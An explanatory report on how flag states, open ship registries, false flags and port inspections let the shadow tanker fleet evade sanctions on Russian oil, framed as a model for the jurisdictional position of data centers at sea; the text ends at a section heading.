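# Flags of convenience and the shadow tanker fleet as a model for data centers at sea

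## How the law of the sea assigns responsibility for a ship

A flag of convenience is the flag of a state with which a shipowner has no tie beyond the registration. Some states register ships for owners from anywhere, and an owner who chooses one of their flags also chooses the law that will govern the ship on the open ocean. The practice is lawful. Since 2022, the owners of hundreds of tankers have used it to get around Western sanctions on Russian oil. Journalists and officials call these tankers the shadow fleet. In this report, the term means ships that carry sanctioned oil and have no owners, managers or insurers in the countries that imposed the sanctions.

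An owner could also choose a flag for a data center, the facility full of computers on which AI models train and run, by putting it on a ship, barge or offshore platform. Rules on AI computing often assume that a data center stands on some state's land. An export license for chips names a country of destination, and an inspector needs an address to visit. A floating data center would raise the question of which government is responsible for it and which others could do anything about it. Tanker owners have been testing this in practice with ships since 2022, so the rules they sail under are a sensible place to begin.

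Most of those rules come from the United Nations (1982) Convention on the Law of the Sea, a treaty in force since 1994. The United States never joined it, but the textbook chapter *Maritime Transit and the High Seas* notes that some American courts treat it as a statement of customary law, the law that binds states through their settled practice.

### Why a ship needs a nationality

Article 89 of the Convention bars any state from claiming sovereignty over the high seas, and Article 87 opens them to every state, including those without a coast. So without some further rule, no state's law would apply on a ship in the middle of the Atlantic, and nobody would be responsible for licensing the captain or investigating a death on board.

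Tomas Heidar (2026) explained in *The Law of the Sea and the International Regulation of Shipping* that a ship's nationality ensures that some state has authority over the vessel and over what people do aboard. Heidar presides over the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, the standing court that the Convention created, and his lecture is a useful guide to how its judges read the treaty. They regard the flag state's exclusive authority as a consequence of the freedom of the seas, because little freedom of navigation would remain if every navy could enforce its own country's law on every ship it met.

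Under Article 91 in Part VII of the treaty, *High Seas*, each state sets its own conditions for granting its nationality to ships. A state may require that its own citizens own the ship, or it may ask for little more than a fee and some paperwork. It must issue documents that prove the ship's right to fly its flag. There must also be a "genuine link" between the state and the ship, but the treaty doesn't define the phrase, and lawyers still argue over what it means.

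Under Article 92, a ship sails under one flag only, and on the high seas it is subject to that state's exclusive jurisdiction, except where treaties provide otherwise. The owner may not change the ship's flag during a voyage or in a port of call unless there is a real transfer of ownership or change of registry. A ship that sails under two flags, using whichever is convenient, loses the protection of both. Other states may treat it as a ship without nationality, which is one of the few grounds on which a foreign warship may board.

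Article 94 lists the duties a flag state takes on in return for this authority. The state must "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control in administrative, technical and social matters" over its ships. It must keep a register and apply its own law to the captain, officers and crew. A qualified surveyor must examine each ship before registration and at intervals afterwards, and the state must see to the ship's construction and equipment, the training and working conditions of the crew, and the prevention of collisions. In all this it must conform to generally accepted international rules, so it cannot invent a lax safety code of its own. It must also hold an inquiry after a serious accident on the high seas that harms foreigners, foreign ships or the environment.

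In a 2015 advisory opinion, the Tribunal addressed a fisheries commission's question about who is responsible when foreign ships fish illegally in a state's waters. As Heidar summarized the opinion, the flag state owes due diligence. It must pass the necessary rules, monitor whether its ships obey them, and investigate when another state reports a violation. It does not have to guarantee that its ships obey, so it is responsible only if it fails to make this effort.

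This duty is fairly weak, and Article 94 provides little means of enforcing it. A government with clear grounds to believe that a flag state has lost control of a ship may report the facts to that state, which must then investigate and, "if appropriate," act. If the flag state does nothing, the complaining government gains no authority over the ship. The Tribunal has not filled this gap because, as Heidar pointed out, it has not yet had a case in which a state registered a ship and then proved unwilling or unable to control it. *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform*, from the London think tank RUSI, concludes that states carry out these articles very unevenly, and often inadequately.

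Scholars long took Article 94 to concern matters such as seaworthiness and crewing. The judges in the 2015 opinion went further, treating the article's list as open-ended and holding that "administrative matters" include keeping flagged ships from undermining the conservation of fish. But they could connect that reading to other articles of the 1982 Convention that deal expressly with fish, and the Convention has no comparable articles on computing. On a plain reading, then, a flag state must make sure that a ship full of computers is seaworthy and properly crewed, but nothing in the treaty specifically requires it to supervise what the computers calculate.

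### From the harbor to the high seas

A ship's flag state stays the same throughout a voyage, while other states gain and lose powers over the ship according to how far it is from their shores. Suppose a Greek company owns a tanker, registers it in Liberia, and sends it with a cargo of crude oil from a Brazilian harbor to Rotterdam. Liberia is the flag state for the whole voyage. Brazil and the Netherlands are port states because the tanker enters their ports. Every country whose waters it crosses on the way is a coastal state, including Brazil once the tanker has left the harbor. Greece does not gain any of these roles merely because the owner has an office there.

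While the tanker loads, it lies in Brazil's internal waters, on the landward side of the baseline. (The baseline is normally the low-water line along the coast, and all the distances below are measured from it.) A state has full sovereignty over its internal waters, and foreign ships have no freedom of navigation there. The Tribunal confirmed this in the case of the *Norstar*, a Panamanian-flagged tanker that Spanish authorities arrested in Palma de Mallorca at Italy's request. As Heidar recounted, the judges held that freedom of navigation does not include a right to leave port for the high seas. A state may also attach conditions to entry, and under Article 25 it may act against an approaching ship to prevent a breach of them. A foreign government has the most power over a ship in port, but only if the ship enters.

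When the tanker leaves the harbor, it enters the territorial sea, which a state may extend up to 12 nautical miles (about 22 kilometers) from the baseline. Part II of the United Nations treaty, *Territorial Sea and Contiguous Zone*, gives the coastal state sovereignty here too, but foreign ships have a right of innocent passage. Passage must be continuous and expeditious. A ship may stop or anchor only as part of ordinary navigation, in an emergency, or to help others in danger. Passage is no longer innocent if the ship threatens the coastal state's peace, good order or security. The treaty lists activities that count as such a threat, including fishing, survey work, willful and serious pollution, interference with the coastal state's communications, and any other activity without a direct bearing on passage.

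Within those limits, the coastal state may regulate traffic, pollution, customs and the protection of cables. It may not impose its own standards for a foreign ship's design, construction, crew or equipment unless they give effect to generally accepted international standards. It also may not charge a toll merely for passage. Article 24 forbids it to discriminate against ships that carry cargo to, from or on behalf of any particular state, which on its face makes it hard to turn a tanker away just because its oil is Russian.

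The coastal state's police should not board a passing ship to investigate a crime committed aboard during the passage unless its effects reach the coastal state or disturb the peace there, the captain or a diplomat of the flag state asks for help, or the case involves drug trafficking. If the crime was committed before the ship entered the territorial sea, and the ship is only passing through from a foreign port, the police generally may not act on board. The treaty makes exceptions for some violations of pollution rules and of the coastal state's economic rights beyond the territorial sea.

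Beyond 12 miles the coastal state's powers shrink quickly. In the contiguous zone, which extends to 24 miles at most, it can still act to prevent or punish breaches of its customs, tax, immigration and health laws on its territory or in its territorial sea. The exclusive economic zone reaches to 200 nautical miles (about 370 kilometers). There, under Article 56 of the United Nations Convention, the coastal state controls the fish, the oil and gas under the seabed, and the energy of wind and currents. It also has jurisdiction over marine research, environmental protection, and artificial islands, installations and structures, so a platform moored there may have a different legal position from a ship sailing by. Under Article 58, a passing tanker keeps the freedom of navigation it would have in mid-ocean. The rules on flags, including the flag state's exclusive jurisdiction, also apply in this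 zone so far as they are compatible with the coastal state's rights. The coastal state's remaining powers over a passing tanker mostly concern pollution.

In the middle of the Atlantic, the tanker is under Liberia's authority alone. Even if it collides with another ship on the high seas, Article 97 allows only the flag state or the home country of the accused to prosecute the officers responsible, and only the flag state may order the ship's detention, even for an investigation. Foreign warships may board a ship on a few specific suspicions, including piracy. A coastal state may also chase a ship onto the high seas if it has good reason to believe the ship broke its laws, as long as the pursuit began in its own waters and was never interrupted. It must stop the pursuit once the ship enters another country's territorial sea.

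A port state has strong powers over a visiting ship, but under the *Norstar* judgment they do not automatically cover everything the ship did at sea. Italy had accused people connected with the ship of tax fraud because it bought fuel tax-free in Italy and sold it to luxury yachts on the high seas. The Tribunal treated refueling other vessels on the high seas as part of the freedom of navigation. It held that, unless a treaty permits it, a state violates that freedom by extending its criminal and customs law to the lawful activities of foreign ships there, even if it waits until the ship is in port to enforce that law.

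On the European side, the tanker passes through the zones in reverse order and also crosses the Strait of Dover. This is a strait used for international navigation, so the ship must proceed without delay. Britain and France, which border it, may set sea lanes and apply international pollution rules but may not obstruct the ship's transit. The tanker then enters Dutch waters and docks in Rotterdam, where Dutch inspectors can board it.

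### The sanctions on Russian oil

As the home of the tanker's owner, Greece had no role in that voyage. But it can still tell a Greek company what business it may do, and Western governments built their oil sanctions on powers of this kind. In December 2022 the EU stopped buying most seaborne Russian crude. With the other members of the G7 group of industrial democracies, it also set a price cap, under which companies in the participating countries may ship or insure Russian crude for other buyers only if the oil sells below a set price. The EU has fixed the cap at $44.10 a barrel until July 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU Council adopts 21st sanctions package against Russia*. PortNews' *EU moves to ban all tankers insured in Russia under new sanctions* (2026) recounts that the EU also began listing individual ships in June 2024. Listed ships are barred from EU ports and cut off from a wide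 range of European maritime services. By July 2026 the list had grown to 673 ships, according to gCaptain's *EU Targets Russian Shadow Fleet, Banks and Crypto in Sweeping 21st Sanctions*.

These measures apply to companies and ports but do not change the tanker's rights at sea. An owner outside the participating countries, with an insurer outside them and a flag from a state that does not enforce the cap, can load Russian oil at any price and sail it past the coasts of the governments that imposed the sanctions. The further the market price rises above the cap, the more such a ship is worth to the seller. North Korea and Iran had, by RUSI's account, used such fleets for 15 to 20 years, but the fleets expanded dramatically after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. When Sweden and Finland pressed the EU to replace the cap with a complete ban on shipping services for Russian oil, Greece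 and Malta, which both have shipping interests in the trade, objected that a ban would only push more of the oil onto shadow tankers. The EU's April 2026 sanctions package included the ban but postponed it indefinitely (The Maritime Executive, *EU Defers its Plan to Fully Ban Maritime Services for Russian Oil*, 2026).

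## How open ship registries work and why they enforce little

The Greek company's tanker could fly Liberia's flag because Liberia runs an open registry, a ship register that accepts owners with no tie to the country. American shipowners were among the first to take advantage of open registries. According to RUSI, some moved their vessels to Panama's register during Prohibition in the 1920s so that they could keep serving alcohol to passengers. Before the United States entered the Second World War, the Neutrality Act kept American-flagged ships out of the war zone, so owners again used Panama's flag to supply the European allies. In both cases, owners kept their ships and their business by changing which country's law applied to the ships.

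Liberia opened its own register in 1948, and the Marshall Islands later joined the competition. At the start of 2026, these two registers and Panama's together held around 45 percent of the world's shipping capacity, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026), a statistical page from the UN's trade and development agency. Ships on Liberia's register had a capacity of 447 million deadweight tons (the usual measure of how much weight a ship can carry), or about 18 percent of the world total of 2.5 billion. Panama had 350 million, or 14 percent, and the Marshall Islands had 318 million, or about 13 percent. Greek companies own more capacity than those of any other country, at 397 million tons, but ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*, a bulletin from a German shipping institute, lists only 789 ships under the Greek flag and about 5,400 under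 Liberia's.

Shipowners choose open registries partly because they cost less. Many national registers require owners to hire some of their crew domestically, at domestic wages, and the government taxes the company's profits. An open registry typically lets the owner hire from anywhere. It charges a registration fee, an annual tax based on the ship's size, and smaller fees for certificates. A small country can earn this income without a port or shipyard, but the income also gives the registry a reason to be lenient. The registry earns as much from a badly run tanker as from a well-run one of the same size, and it loses that income if it removes the ship from its register. If the tanker spills its oil, the spill will probably pollute another country's coast.

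### From application to certificate

Suppose the Greek company sells its aging tanker, and the buyer wants a new flag. No binding international framework governs ship registration, according to Professional Mariner's *New IMO guidelines target ships flying false flags*, so each registry decides how to handle the application. The *Guidelines on the Registration of Ships* (2026) from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, describe what a careful registry would do. They are voluntary, but they make a useful checklist because a less careful registry can cut corners at each step.

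The buyer usually begins by setting up a shell company that owns only the tanker and appears on the register as its owner. A careful registry asks for the company's incorporation papers, lists of directors and shareholders, and passports, and confirms that whoever signs the application has the authority to do so. But the registry most needs to identify the beneficial owner, the person or firm that ultimately controls the ship and profits from it. If the shell company's shareholder is another company in another country, the registry has to repeat the inquiry there. However, the guidelines treat beneficial ownership information as one alternative in a list of documents to check "as applicable," so a registry that stops at the first shell company can still claim to have followed them. According to RUSI, open registries often do not verify the beneficial owner.

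The registry should then identify the ship. Most large merchant ships have an IMO number, which stays the same for the ship's whole life, even if its name or flag changes. The registry can use that number to look up the ship's past in the IMO's database. It can also read the Continuous Synopsis Record, a running history of the ship's flags, owners and managers.

Cameroon's maritime administration has no access to platforms for reviewing a ship's flag history, according to allAfrica's *Can Cameroon Reclaim Its Maritime Flag After Shadow Fleet Abuse?*. As a result, it has registered tankers that had already sailed under a false flag, meaning that they had claimed a registration that the named state never validly granted. In *June 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*, a bulletin from the research group CREA, Wickenden and Levi (2026) found seven such ships among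 22 sanctioned tankers that left Cameroon's flag in May 2026.

The next check is for sanctions, and a registry can follow the procedure fully and still accept the tanker. It should screen the ship and its owner, operator, manager and financiers against the UN Security Council's list and "relevant national sanctions lists." Russia has a veto in the Security Council, so the UN has never sanctioned its oil exports. The EU's list of tankers binds European companies, but a registry in Africa may conclude that the list isn't relevant to it. The registry can then lawfully register a tanker that no EU port will admit, unless its own country's law forbids this.

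To rule out a second flag, the new registry should also ask for a deletion certificate, which proves that the previous registry has removed the ship. Obtaining one takes time, and a tanker earns nothing while it waits in port, so many registries grant provisional registration first. At that stage, the IMO guidelines allow the buyer to submit a certificate from the old registry showing who owns the ship and that there are no mortgages or other claims on it. The deletion certificate must then arrive before permanent registration. A provisional certificate is often valid for several months, so a ship can trade under the flag during that time even if the missing papers never arrive.

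Requiring a complete set of papers doesn't keep out a ship that another registry has expelled. The ship must have been deleted from its old register, and an expelled ship can meet that requirement as well as any other. RUSI found that ships removed for breaching sanctions can often secure a new flag within days.

Many states delegate the survey that Article 94 requires to classification societies, private bodies that certify that ships meet technical standards. The society inspects the hull and machinery and issues safety certificates on the flag state's behalf. The shipowner normally chooses and pays the society. The leading societies have reputations to protect, but the owner of a ship in poor condition can look for a less demanding one, and it is then up to the flag state to notice that the society is lax. The flag state should monitor the societies it authorizes and check that the ship's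 insurance is real. Both tasks require trained staff, so a registry that wants to keep its fees low has an incentive to do less of them.

If everything is in order, the registry issues a certificate that gives the tanker its nationality. The registry should keep monitoring the ship and may remove it from the register for repeated safety failures or forged papers. These checks don't cover the purpose of a voyage or the work done on board. A registry that followed the guidelines would require much the same papers for a ship full of computers as for a tanker, and the guidelines would give it no reason to ask what the computers were for.

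### Registries in private hands

A state can hire a company to run its ship registry. LISCR, which runs Liberia's registry, gives an address in Dulles, Virginia, in its *LEG 113 meeting summary* (2026). The arrangement is legal, and the state remains responsible for the ships. But it works only if the government can supervise the company, which is difficult for a small maritime administration with a contractor on another continent.

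Intershipping Services LLC, a private company in the United Arab Emirates, ran the ship register of Gabon, in Central Africa. After Liberia struck off tankers belonging to Sovcomflot, Russia's state-owned shipping company, Gabon rapidly gave them its flag, according to RUSI. Wickenden and Levi report that Gabon's register had 127 sanctioned tankers by early 2024. The same company also managed the register of Comoros, an island state in the Indian Ocean, which reached 107 sanctioned tankers in mid-2025.

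In July 2025 the UK and the EU sanctioned Intershipping Services for facilitating Russian energy sales. They had never before sanctioned a registry operator. By June 2026 Gabon had no sanctioned tankers left, and Comoros had 14. The sanctions probably helped, but Gabon's count had peaked more than a year before they were imposed, so they cannot explain the whole decline.

Cameroon's register had a different weakness, because forgers were issuing certificates in the government's name. The number of sanctioned tankers reported under its flag rose from 10 in June 2025 to 143 in early 2026, rising by 39 in November alone. Only Russia's register had more. Cameroon's shipping rules date from the 1960s, and its four maritime districts register ships without a connected system. According to allAfrica, officials said intermediaries in Turkey, Montenegro and Georgia used online platforms to forge the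 signatures of the four district heads and produce false registration certificates. An unnamed expert suspected that the forgers had help from inside the administration.

Some of these ships used forged registrations, but others had obtained Cameroon's flag through the proper channels. In a communiqué dated February 6, 2026, the transport ministry suspended new registrations for international shipping, according to The Maritime Executive's *Cameroon Suspends International Registry Citing Fraud* (2026). The suspension did not affect ships already registered, and 141 sanctioned tankers were still under the flag at the end of April. The minister also wrote to the IMO that he had struck 39 vessels off the register, found another 16 using the flag without authorization, and exposed two fraudulent registration websites, according to Maritime Review's *Cameroon moves to purge flag register of rogue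 vessels*. allAfrica's *Pavillon camerounais usurpé* (2026) noted that some ships kept using the flag after their removal. By the end of June, the number of sanctioned tankers under the flag had fallen to 116.

Forgers can invent a registry outright. A crude oil tanker called the *Range Vale* appeared off Germany with papers from a "Zimbabwe Maritime Authority," and the government of Zimbabwe, which is landlocked, replied that no such body existed, Maritime Review reported. The ship now sails under Sierra Leone's flag, according to ISS, a South African security think tank. The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions* reports that Windward, a company that analyzes shipping data, identified 22 fraudulent registries in the second quarter of 2026. The IMO's list of falsely flagged ships had grown to 580, from 470 at the end of 2025.

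Outsiders sometimes struggle to tell a lax registry from a false one. Wickenden and Levi describe Equatorial Guinea as the next registry to take in sanctioned tankers, with the number rising from 2 in December 2025 to 27 in June 2026, but Windward listed it among the false flags that had newly appeared in early 2026. The distinction matters to a foreign navy because only a genuine registration, even with a lax registry, gives a ship its flag state's protection at sea.

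### Why the genuine link has little effect

Article 91 of the Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but this has not stopped shell companies from registering ships through offices on other continents. Guinea and Guinea-Bissau each argued before the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that a ship lacked this link, and the judges rejected the argument both times.

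The first case concerned the *Saiga*, a tanker registered in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, a small Caribbean state. The ship had a Cypriot owner, a Scottish manager, a Swiss charterer and a Ukrainian crew. Guinea arrested it in 1997 for selling fuel to fishing boats off its coast, and argued that it did not have to recognize the ship's nationality because there was no genuine link between the ship and its flag state. In *M/V Saiga (No. 2)*, decided in 1999, the Tribunal held that the genuine link requirement is meant to make flag states carry out their duties more effectively, not to give other states grounds for challenging a registration.

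The judges relied partly on the history of the phrase "genuine link". In the 1950s, the UN's International Law Commission had proposed that other states should recognize a ship's nationality only if such a link existed, but governments left this condition out of the treaty they adopted in 1958. Guinea also pointed out that the *Saiga*'s provisional certificate had expired before the arrest. The Tribunal still accepted the ship's nationality, in part because Saint Vincent had consistently treated the ship as its own.

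In *M/V Virginia G* (2014), the Tribunal held that the "genuine link" requirement obliges a state to exercise effective jurisdiction and control over a ship once it has registered it. The link is not a condition that the ship must meet before registration. Guinea-Bissau had arrested a Panamanian-flagged tanker for refueling fishing boats and objected that neither the owner nor the crew came from Panama. The Tribunal found that Panama had met the requirement.

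The judges' interpretation makes the genuine link little more than a restatement of the duties in Article 94, which other governments can do little to enforce. But the judges had good reason to be cautious, because if any navy could decide for itself that a registration lacked a genuine link, it could treat the ship as stateless and board it. According to ISL, the ten largest open registries alone hold 55 percent of the world's merchant tonnage, so this would put a great deal of ordinary trade at risk.

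In 1986, governments tried to define the phrase more firmly in the UN Convention on Conditions for Registration of Ships. The treaty would have required a flag state's citizens to take part in owning or crewing its ships, and each shipowning company to have an office, or at least a representative, in the country. It never took effect, because it needed forty member states with a quarter of the world's tonnage and only about fifteen states joined.

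The remaining check is the IMO's audit of how well member states apply its rules, including their duties as flag states. The audit began as a voluntary scheme in 2006 and became mandatory in 2016. But, as RUSI points out, it imposes no binding corrective measures and doesn't address sanctioned ships that move from one registry to the next.

### The case for the large registries

Most ships in open registries have nothing to do with Russian oil, and the largest of these registries do well on ordinary measures of safety. The International Chamber of Shipping, a federation of shipowners' associations, assesses flag states each year on 19 criteria, including their port inspection records and the treaties they have ratified. In the latest assessment, the Bahamas, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and Panama each had at most one negative mark, according to MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026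 Flag State Performance Table* (2026). This puts them level with Japan and Greece. The Chamber has an interest in these results, because its members use these flags. Panama's rating from port inspectors varies by region. Lloyd's List noted that it is on the "grey" list of the European inspection agreement but on the better "white" list of its Asia-Pacific counterpart.

The large registries have also given up some business. Panama has struck off more than 650 vessels since 2019, after diplomatic pressure. Wickenden and Levi report that it was once the largest registry for Russian shadow tankers, with 193, but had only 14 by June 2026. Panama has also stopped registering tankers and bulk carriers more than 15 years old because, it said, ships above that age, including general cargo vessels, accounted for more than 70 percent of detentions between 2023 and mid-2025. Its fleet shrank by 1.9 percent,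 which Lloyd's List called unsurprising given the removals and the new age limit.

Panama could accept this loss because it has many reputable customers, who would suffer delays if port inspectors began to distrust its flag. A registry that has just opened to foreign ships has few such customers to lose. This limits what outside pressure on the large registries can achieve. RUSI found that smaller registries, including those of Cameroon, Comoros, Gambia and Sierra Leone, quickly absorb the ships that others expel.

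### Proposals for reform

Some registries have tried to stop expelled ships from joining another registry. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands belong to the Registry Information Sharing Compact, whose members use a shared database to warn each other about problem ships. In 2025 it had only 13 members, after it expelled the Cook Islands. The database helps a registry that wants to refuse a bad ship but doesn't know its history. It would probably have made no difference to the Sovcomflot tankers, because their owner was well known. No rule requires registries outside the compact to share what they know.

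RUSI itself proposes applying financial pressure through the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. More than 200 jurisdictions take part, and evaluators assess how well each one applies the standards. A country that does badly can be put on a public grey list or blacklist, after which banks and investors treat it as a greater risk. For a small country, that could easily cost more than a ship registry brings in.

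Under RUSI's plan, the evaluators would also examine whether a country's registry identifies beneficial owners, screens for sanctions and verifies insurance. Governments would have to answer for registry companies on their territory, so the United Arab Emirates would have shared responsibility for Gabon's register. The FATF's regional partner for Asia and the Pacific has already assessed some registries. In 2024 it judged the Marshall Islands' registry "well regulated," but found too little oversight of sanctions at Nauru's and called for an urgent review.

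However, the FATF's rules cover only UN sanctions. A registry could pass its evaluation by refusing every ship linked to North Korea's nuclear program, and still register a tanker that only Western governments had sanctioned. RUSI acknowledges this limit, but argues that better checks on owners would make other sanctions harder to evade too. That is plausible when a registry doesn't know who owns a ship, but less convincing for a tanker on the EU's public list, which a registry may accept knowingly. For those tankers, the sanctions on Intershipping Services look like a more direct remedy, because they punished the operator for registering such ships.

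The IMO's legal committee approved the guidelines in April 2026. It had expected to finish them in 2027, according to IMO's *Legal Committee work on fraudulent registration of ships*. PortCalls' *IMO Legal Committee approves new ship registration guidelines* (2026) reported that the committee noted a rise in the number of ships under false flags, with 529 recorded in the past year. LISCR, a large open registry, took part in the working group on the guidelines and so had a say in the text.

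The guidelines' most practical suggestions concern forgery. They recommend that registries put security features such as QR codes on their certificates and run public websites where port officials can immediately confirm that a certificate is real. Registries that strike off a ship for violations or forged papers should also notify the administrator of the IMO numbers, which could help the next registry learn of the removal. These measures would suit a government that wants to regain control of its flag. Cameroon may be one, as it has discussed reform of its registry with the United States, according to bne IntelliNews' *Cameroon discusses ship-registry reform with US amid Russian shadow-fleet concerns*. But each registry decides whether to adopt the measures, so one that profits from sanctioned tankers can ignore them.

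## How port inspections work and which ships they miss

A government that distrusts a ship's registry can inspect the ship when it comes into port, under a system called port-state control. Once the Liberian-flagged tanker docks in Rotterdam, Dutch inspectors may board it to inspect its fire pumps, certificates and working conditions, and they can stop it from leaving if they find it dangerous. Port-state control is the main remedy for weak flag states because it applies to any foreign ship that calls, however little its registry checked.

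If only one port were strict, bad ships would go to the harbor next door, so governments coordinate. In 1982 the maritime authorities of fourteen European countries agreed to share the work under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (MoU), which is less formal than a treaty, according to a Paris MoU press release (2026). It now has 27 active members, which cover Canada and most of coastal Europe. Eight other regions have similar agreements, including the Asia-Pacific, where the Tokyo MOU has 22 full members, among them China and Russia. The United States Coast Guard runs its own inspections.

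### From arrival to detention

European inspectors can't board every ship, so they use a shared database called THETIS to see which arrivals are due for inspection, based on a risk profile for each ship. The UK P&I Club, a mutual insurer owned by shipowners, explained in a presentation how the profile is scored. Oil, gas and chemical tankers, bulk carriers and passenger ships start with 2 points. Any ship more than 12 years old gets 1 point. A flag with a bad inspection record adds 1 or 2 points, a poorly performing classification society adds 1, and a poorly performing management company adds 2. Two or more detentions in the past 36 months add another point. A ship with at least 5 points is high risk.

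A 20-year-old oil tanker therefore has 3 points, not counting its flag. Under Liberia's flag, which has a good record, it stays at 3 and counts as standard risk if nothing else is wrong. Under Cameroon's flag, it reaches 5 and becomes high risk.

The Danish Maritime Authority's *Ship risk profile* lists the conditions a ship must meet to count as low risk. Its flag must have a good record and an IMO audit, and its management company and classification society must perform well. Inspectors must also have examined the ship at least once in the past 36 months and found no more than five faults each time.

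A ship's risk profile determines how often inspectors come aboard. Under the Paris MoU's *Selection scheme*, a high-risk ship becomes due 5 to 6 months after its last inspection in the region, a standard-risk ship after 10 to 12 months, and a low-risk ship after 24 to 36 months. Inspectors may board once this window opens. After it closes, they must inspect the ship at its next port call, according to the Danish Maritime Authority's *Inspection intervals*. Events such as a serious complaint or accident can trigger an extra inspection in between.

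High-risk ships get a more thorough examination, called an expanded inspection. So do tankers, bulk carriers and passenger ships more than 12 years old, according to *MSN 1832 (M) Amendment 2* (2025), a British government notice on port inspection rules. Inspectors record each fault as a deficiency, which must be fixed. In 2025 they recorded about 51,800 deficiencies, or roughly three per inspection, according to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Fire safety accounted for 17 percent of them. Faulty fire doors and missing or defective employment agreements were among the most common.

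Most deficiencies don't stop a voyage. Inspectors detain a ship when its condition or crew falls so far short of the international conventions that sailing would endanger people or pose an unreasonable threat to the marine environment. The owner then has to pay for repairs while the ship earns nothing, which gives the owner a financial reason to maintain the ship even if its registry doesn't require it.

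The last step is refusal of access, which bars a ship from ports throughout the region. Paris MoU members imposed 19 of these bans in 2025, the most since before the pandemic, and 45 over three years. Of the 45, 33 were for repeated detentions, 11 were for ships that never arrived at the repair yard they had permission to sail to, and one was for a ship that left port despite being detained. Panamanian ships received seven bans and Cameroonian ships six, although inspectors examined Panamanian ships about forty times as often.

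An owner can shed part of a bad record by changing flags. The Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* lists 52 ships that inspectors had detained at least three times within twelve months, 20 of which appear under more than one flag. One ship sailed under the flags of Belize, Panama and Tanzania, first as *Primrose 6969* and then as *HH Woodchip*, with the same management company throughout. A ship's detentions remain attached to its IMO number, but they add only 1 point to its European risk profile, while a bad flag adds up to 2.

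### How inspectors rank flags

The Paris MoU sorts flags into a white, a grey and a black list according to how often inspectors detained their ships over three years. A raw detention rate would be unfair to small registries, because one unlucky inspection can double it. The Paris MoU's *Explanatory note* (2026) therefore sets two limits that depend on the number of inspections:

Black-list limit = N·p + 0.5 + z·√(N·p·(1 − p))

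White-list limit = N·p − 0.5 − z·√(N·p·(1 − p))

N is the number of inspections, and p is the yardstick, a detention rate of 7 percent (0.07). N·p is the number of detentions expected from a flag that matches the yardstick. The square root measures how far the count would typically stray from that number by chance. Multiplying it by z, which is 1.645, leaves only about a 5 percent chance that a flag at the yardstick would cross a given limit. The 0.5 is a correction needed because detentions are whole numbers.

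Suppose inspectors have examined a flag's ships 100 times. The expected number of detentions is 7, with a standard deviation of 2.55. Multiplying the standard deviation by 1.645 and adding a correction of 0.5 gives a margin of 4.7, so the limits are 11.7 and 2.3. A flag with 12 or more detentions goes on the black list, one with 2 or fewer goes on the white list, and one with 3 to 11 goes on the grey list.

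The Paris MoU ranks flags within the black list by raising the yardstick 3 percentage points at a time and repeating the calculation. Cameroon, at the bottom, had 44 detentions in 138 inspections, which would exceed the limit even with a yardstick of 25 percent.

The formula has two weaknesses. It applies only to flags with at least 30 inspections in three years, so a registry whose ships avoid European ports gets no rating, and its ships get no points for their flag. The yardstick is also lenient, because inspectors detain ships in only about 4 percent of inspections. Panama's detention rate of 5.9 percent over the three years is worse than average but low enough for the white list.

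The current lists are valid until July 6, 2027, when a simpler method takes effect. The Paris MoU's *Information on new RO performance calculation* describes the method for classification societies and calls it consistent with the treatment of flag states. A society will rate as high if its detention rate is below the overall average, low if its rate is at least twice the average, and medium otherwise. If flags face the same test, Panama would rate as medium on its 2023–2025 record, and so would Liberia, with a detention rate of 4.4 percent. Societies with few inspections will also get a rating, under separate criteria. Applying those criteria to flags would provide ratings for registries whose ships are rarely inspected in Europe. The Tokyo MOU, which uses the Paris MoU's current formula, plans to adopt a harmonized method in January 2028.

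### Where the shadow fleet's flags stand

European inspectors carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025 and detained ships in 688 of them. The detention rate rose to 4.18 percent, from 4.03 percent in 2024 and 3.81 percent in 2023, and the Paris MoU could not trace the rise to any one kind of fault. In the Asia-Pacific, inspectors carried out a record 35,546 inspections, which led to 1,255 detentions. The detention rate there fell to 3.53 percent from 3.71 percent the year before. Inspectors checked about two-thirds of the ships that visited the region.

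The table compares registries that have registered tankers carrying Russian oil, using the lists in force since July 2026. The Asia-Pacific ratings come from the Tokyo MOU's *Flag Performance List*, where a low rating corresponds to black and a high rating to white.

| Flag | Paris MoU: detentions / inspections, 2023–2025 | Paris rating | Tokyo MOU: detentions / inspections, 2023–2025 | Tokyo rating |
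|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameroon | 44 / 138 | Black | 52 / 218 | Low |
| Comoros | 59 / 254 | Black | 25 / 172 | Low |
| Sierra Leone | 10 / 172 | Grey | 163 / 1,197 | Low |
| Cook Islands | 6 / 68 | Grey | 20 / 112 | Low |
| Gambia | Too few to rank | None | 19 / 56 | Low |
| Gabon | Too few to rank | None | 10 / 99 | Medium |
| Russia | 5 / 83 | Grey | 24 / 471 | Medium |
| Panama | 338 / 5,731 | White | 1,198 / 26,416 | High |
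| Liberia | 276 / 6,319 | White | 476 / 13,683 | High |

Panama's rating has improved since Lloyd's List reported it as grey. Gambia has the worst rating in the Asia-Pacific, and 53 of its 56 inspections there took place in 2025, so its register must have grown suddenly. Inspectors in Europe checked Gambian ships only eight times that year and detained none. An aging tanker under Gambia's flag would therefore get no flag points in Europe, despite the flag's record in Asia.

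Flag ratings are also slow to reflect ships' moves to new registries. Equatorial Guinea, which Wickenden and Levi identified as the next registry to take in sanctioned tankers, does not appear in either region's 2025 inspection figures.

A registry's bad rating doesn't show that inspectors have caught its shadow tankers. General cargo ships accounted for 283 of Europe's 688 detentions in 2025. Inspectors detained ordinary oil tankers in 2.7 percent of inspections, well below the average for all ships. The tankers that call at European ports mostly work for customers who care about the ships' condition, and tankers carrying sanctioned oil mostly stay away. For tankers that stay away, a black-listed flag is better read as a sign of how carelessly the registry accepts ships in general.

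### The ports and waters that inspectors don't reach

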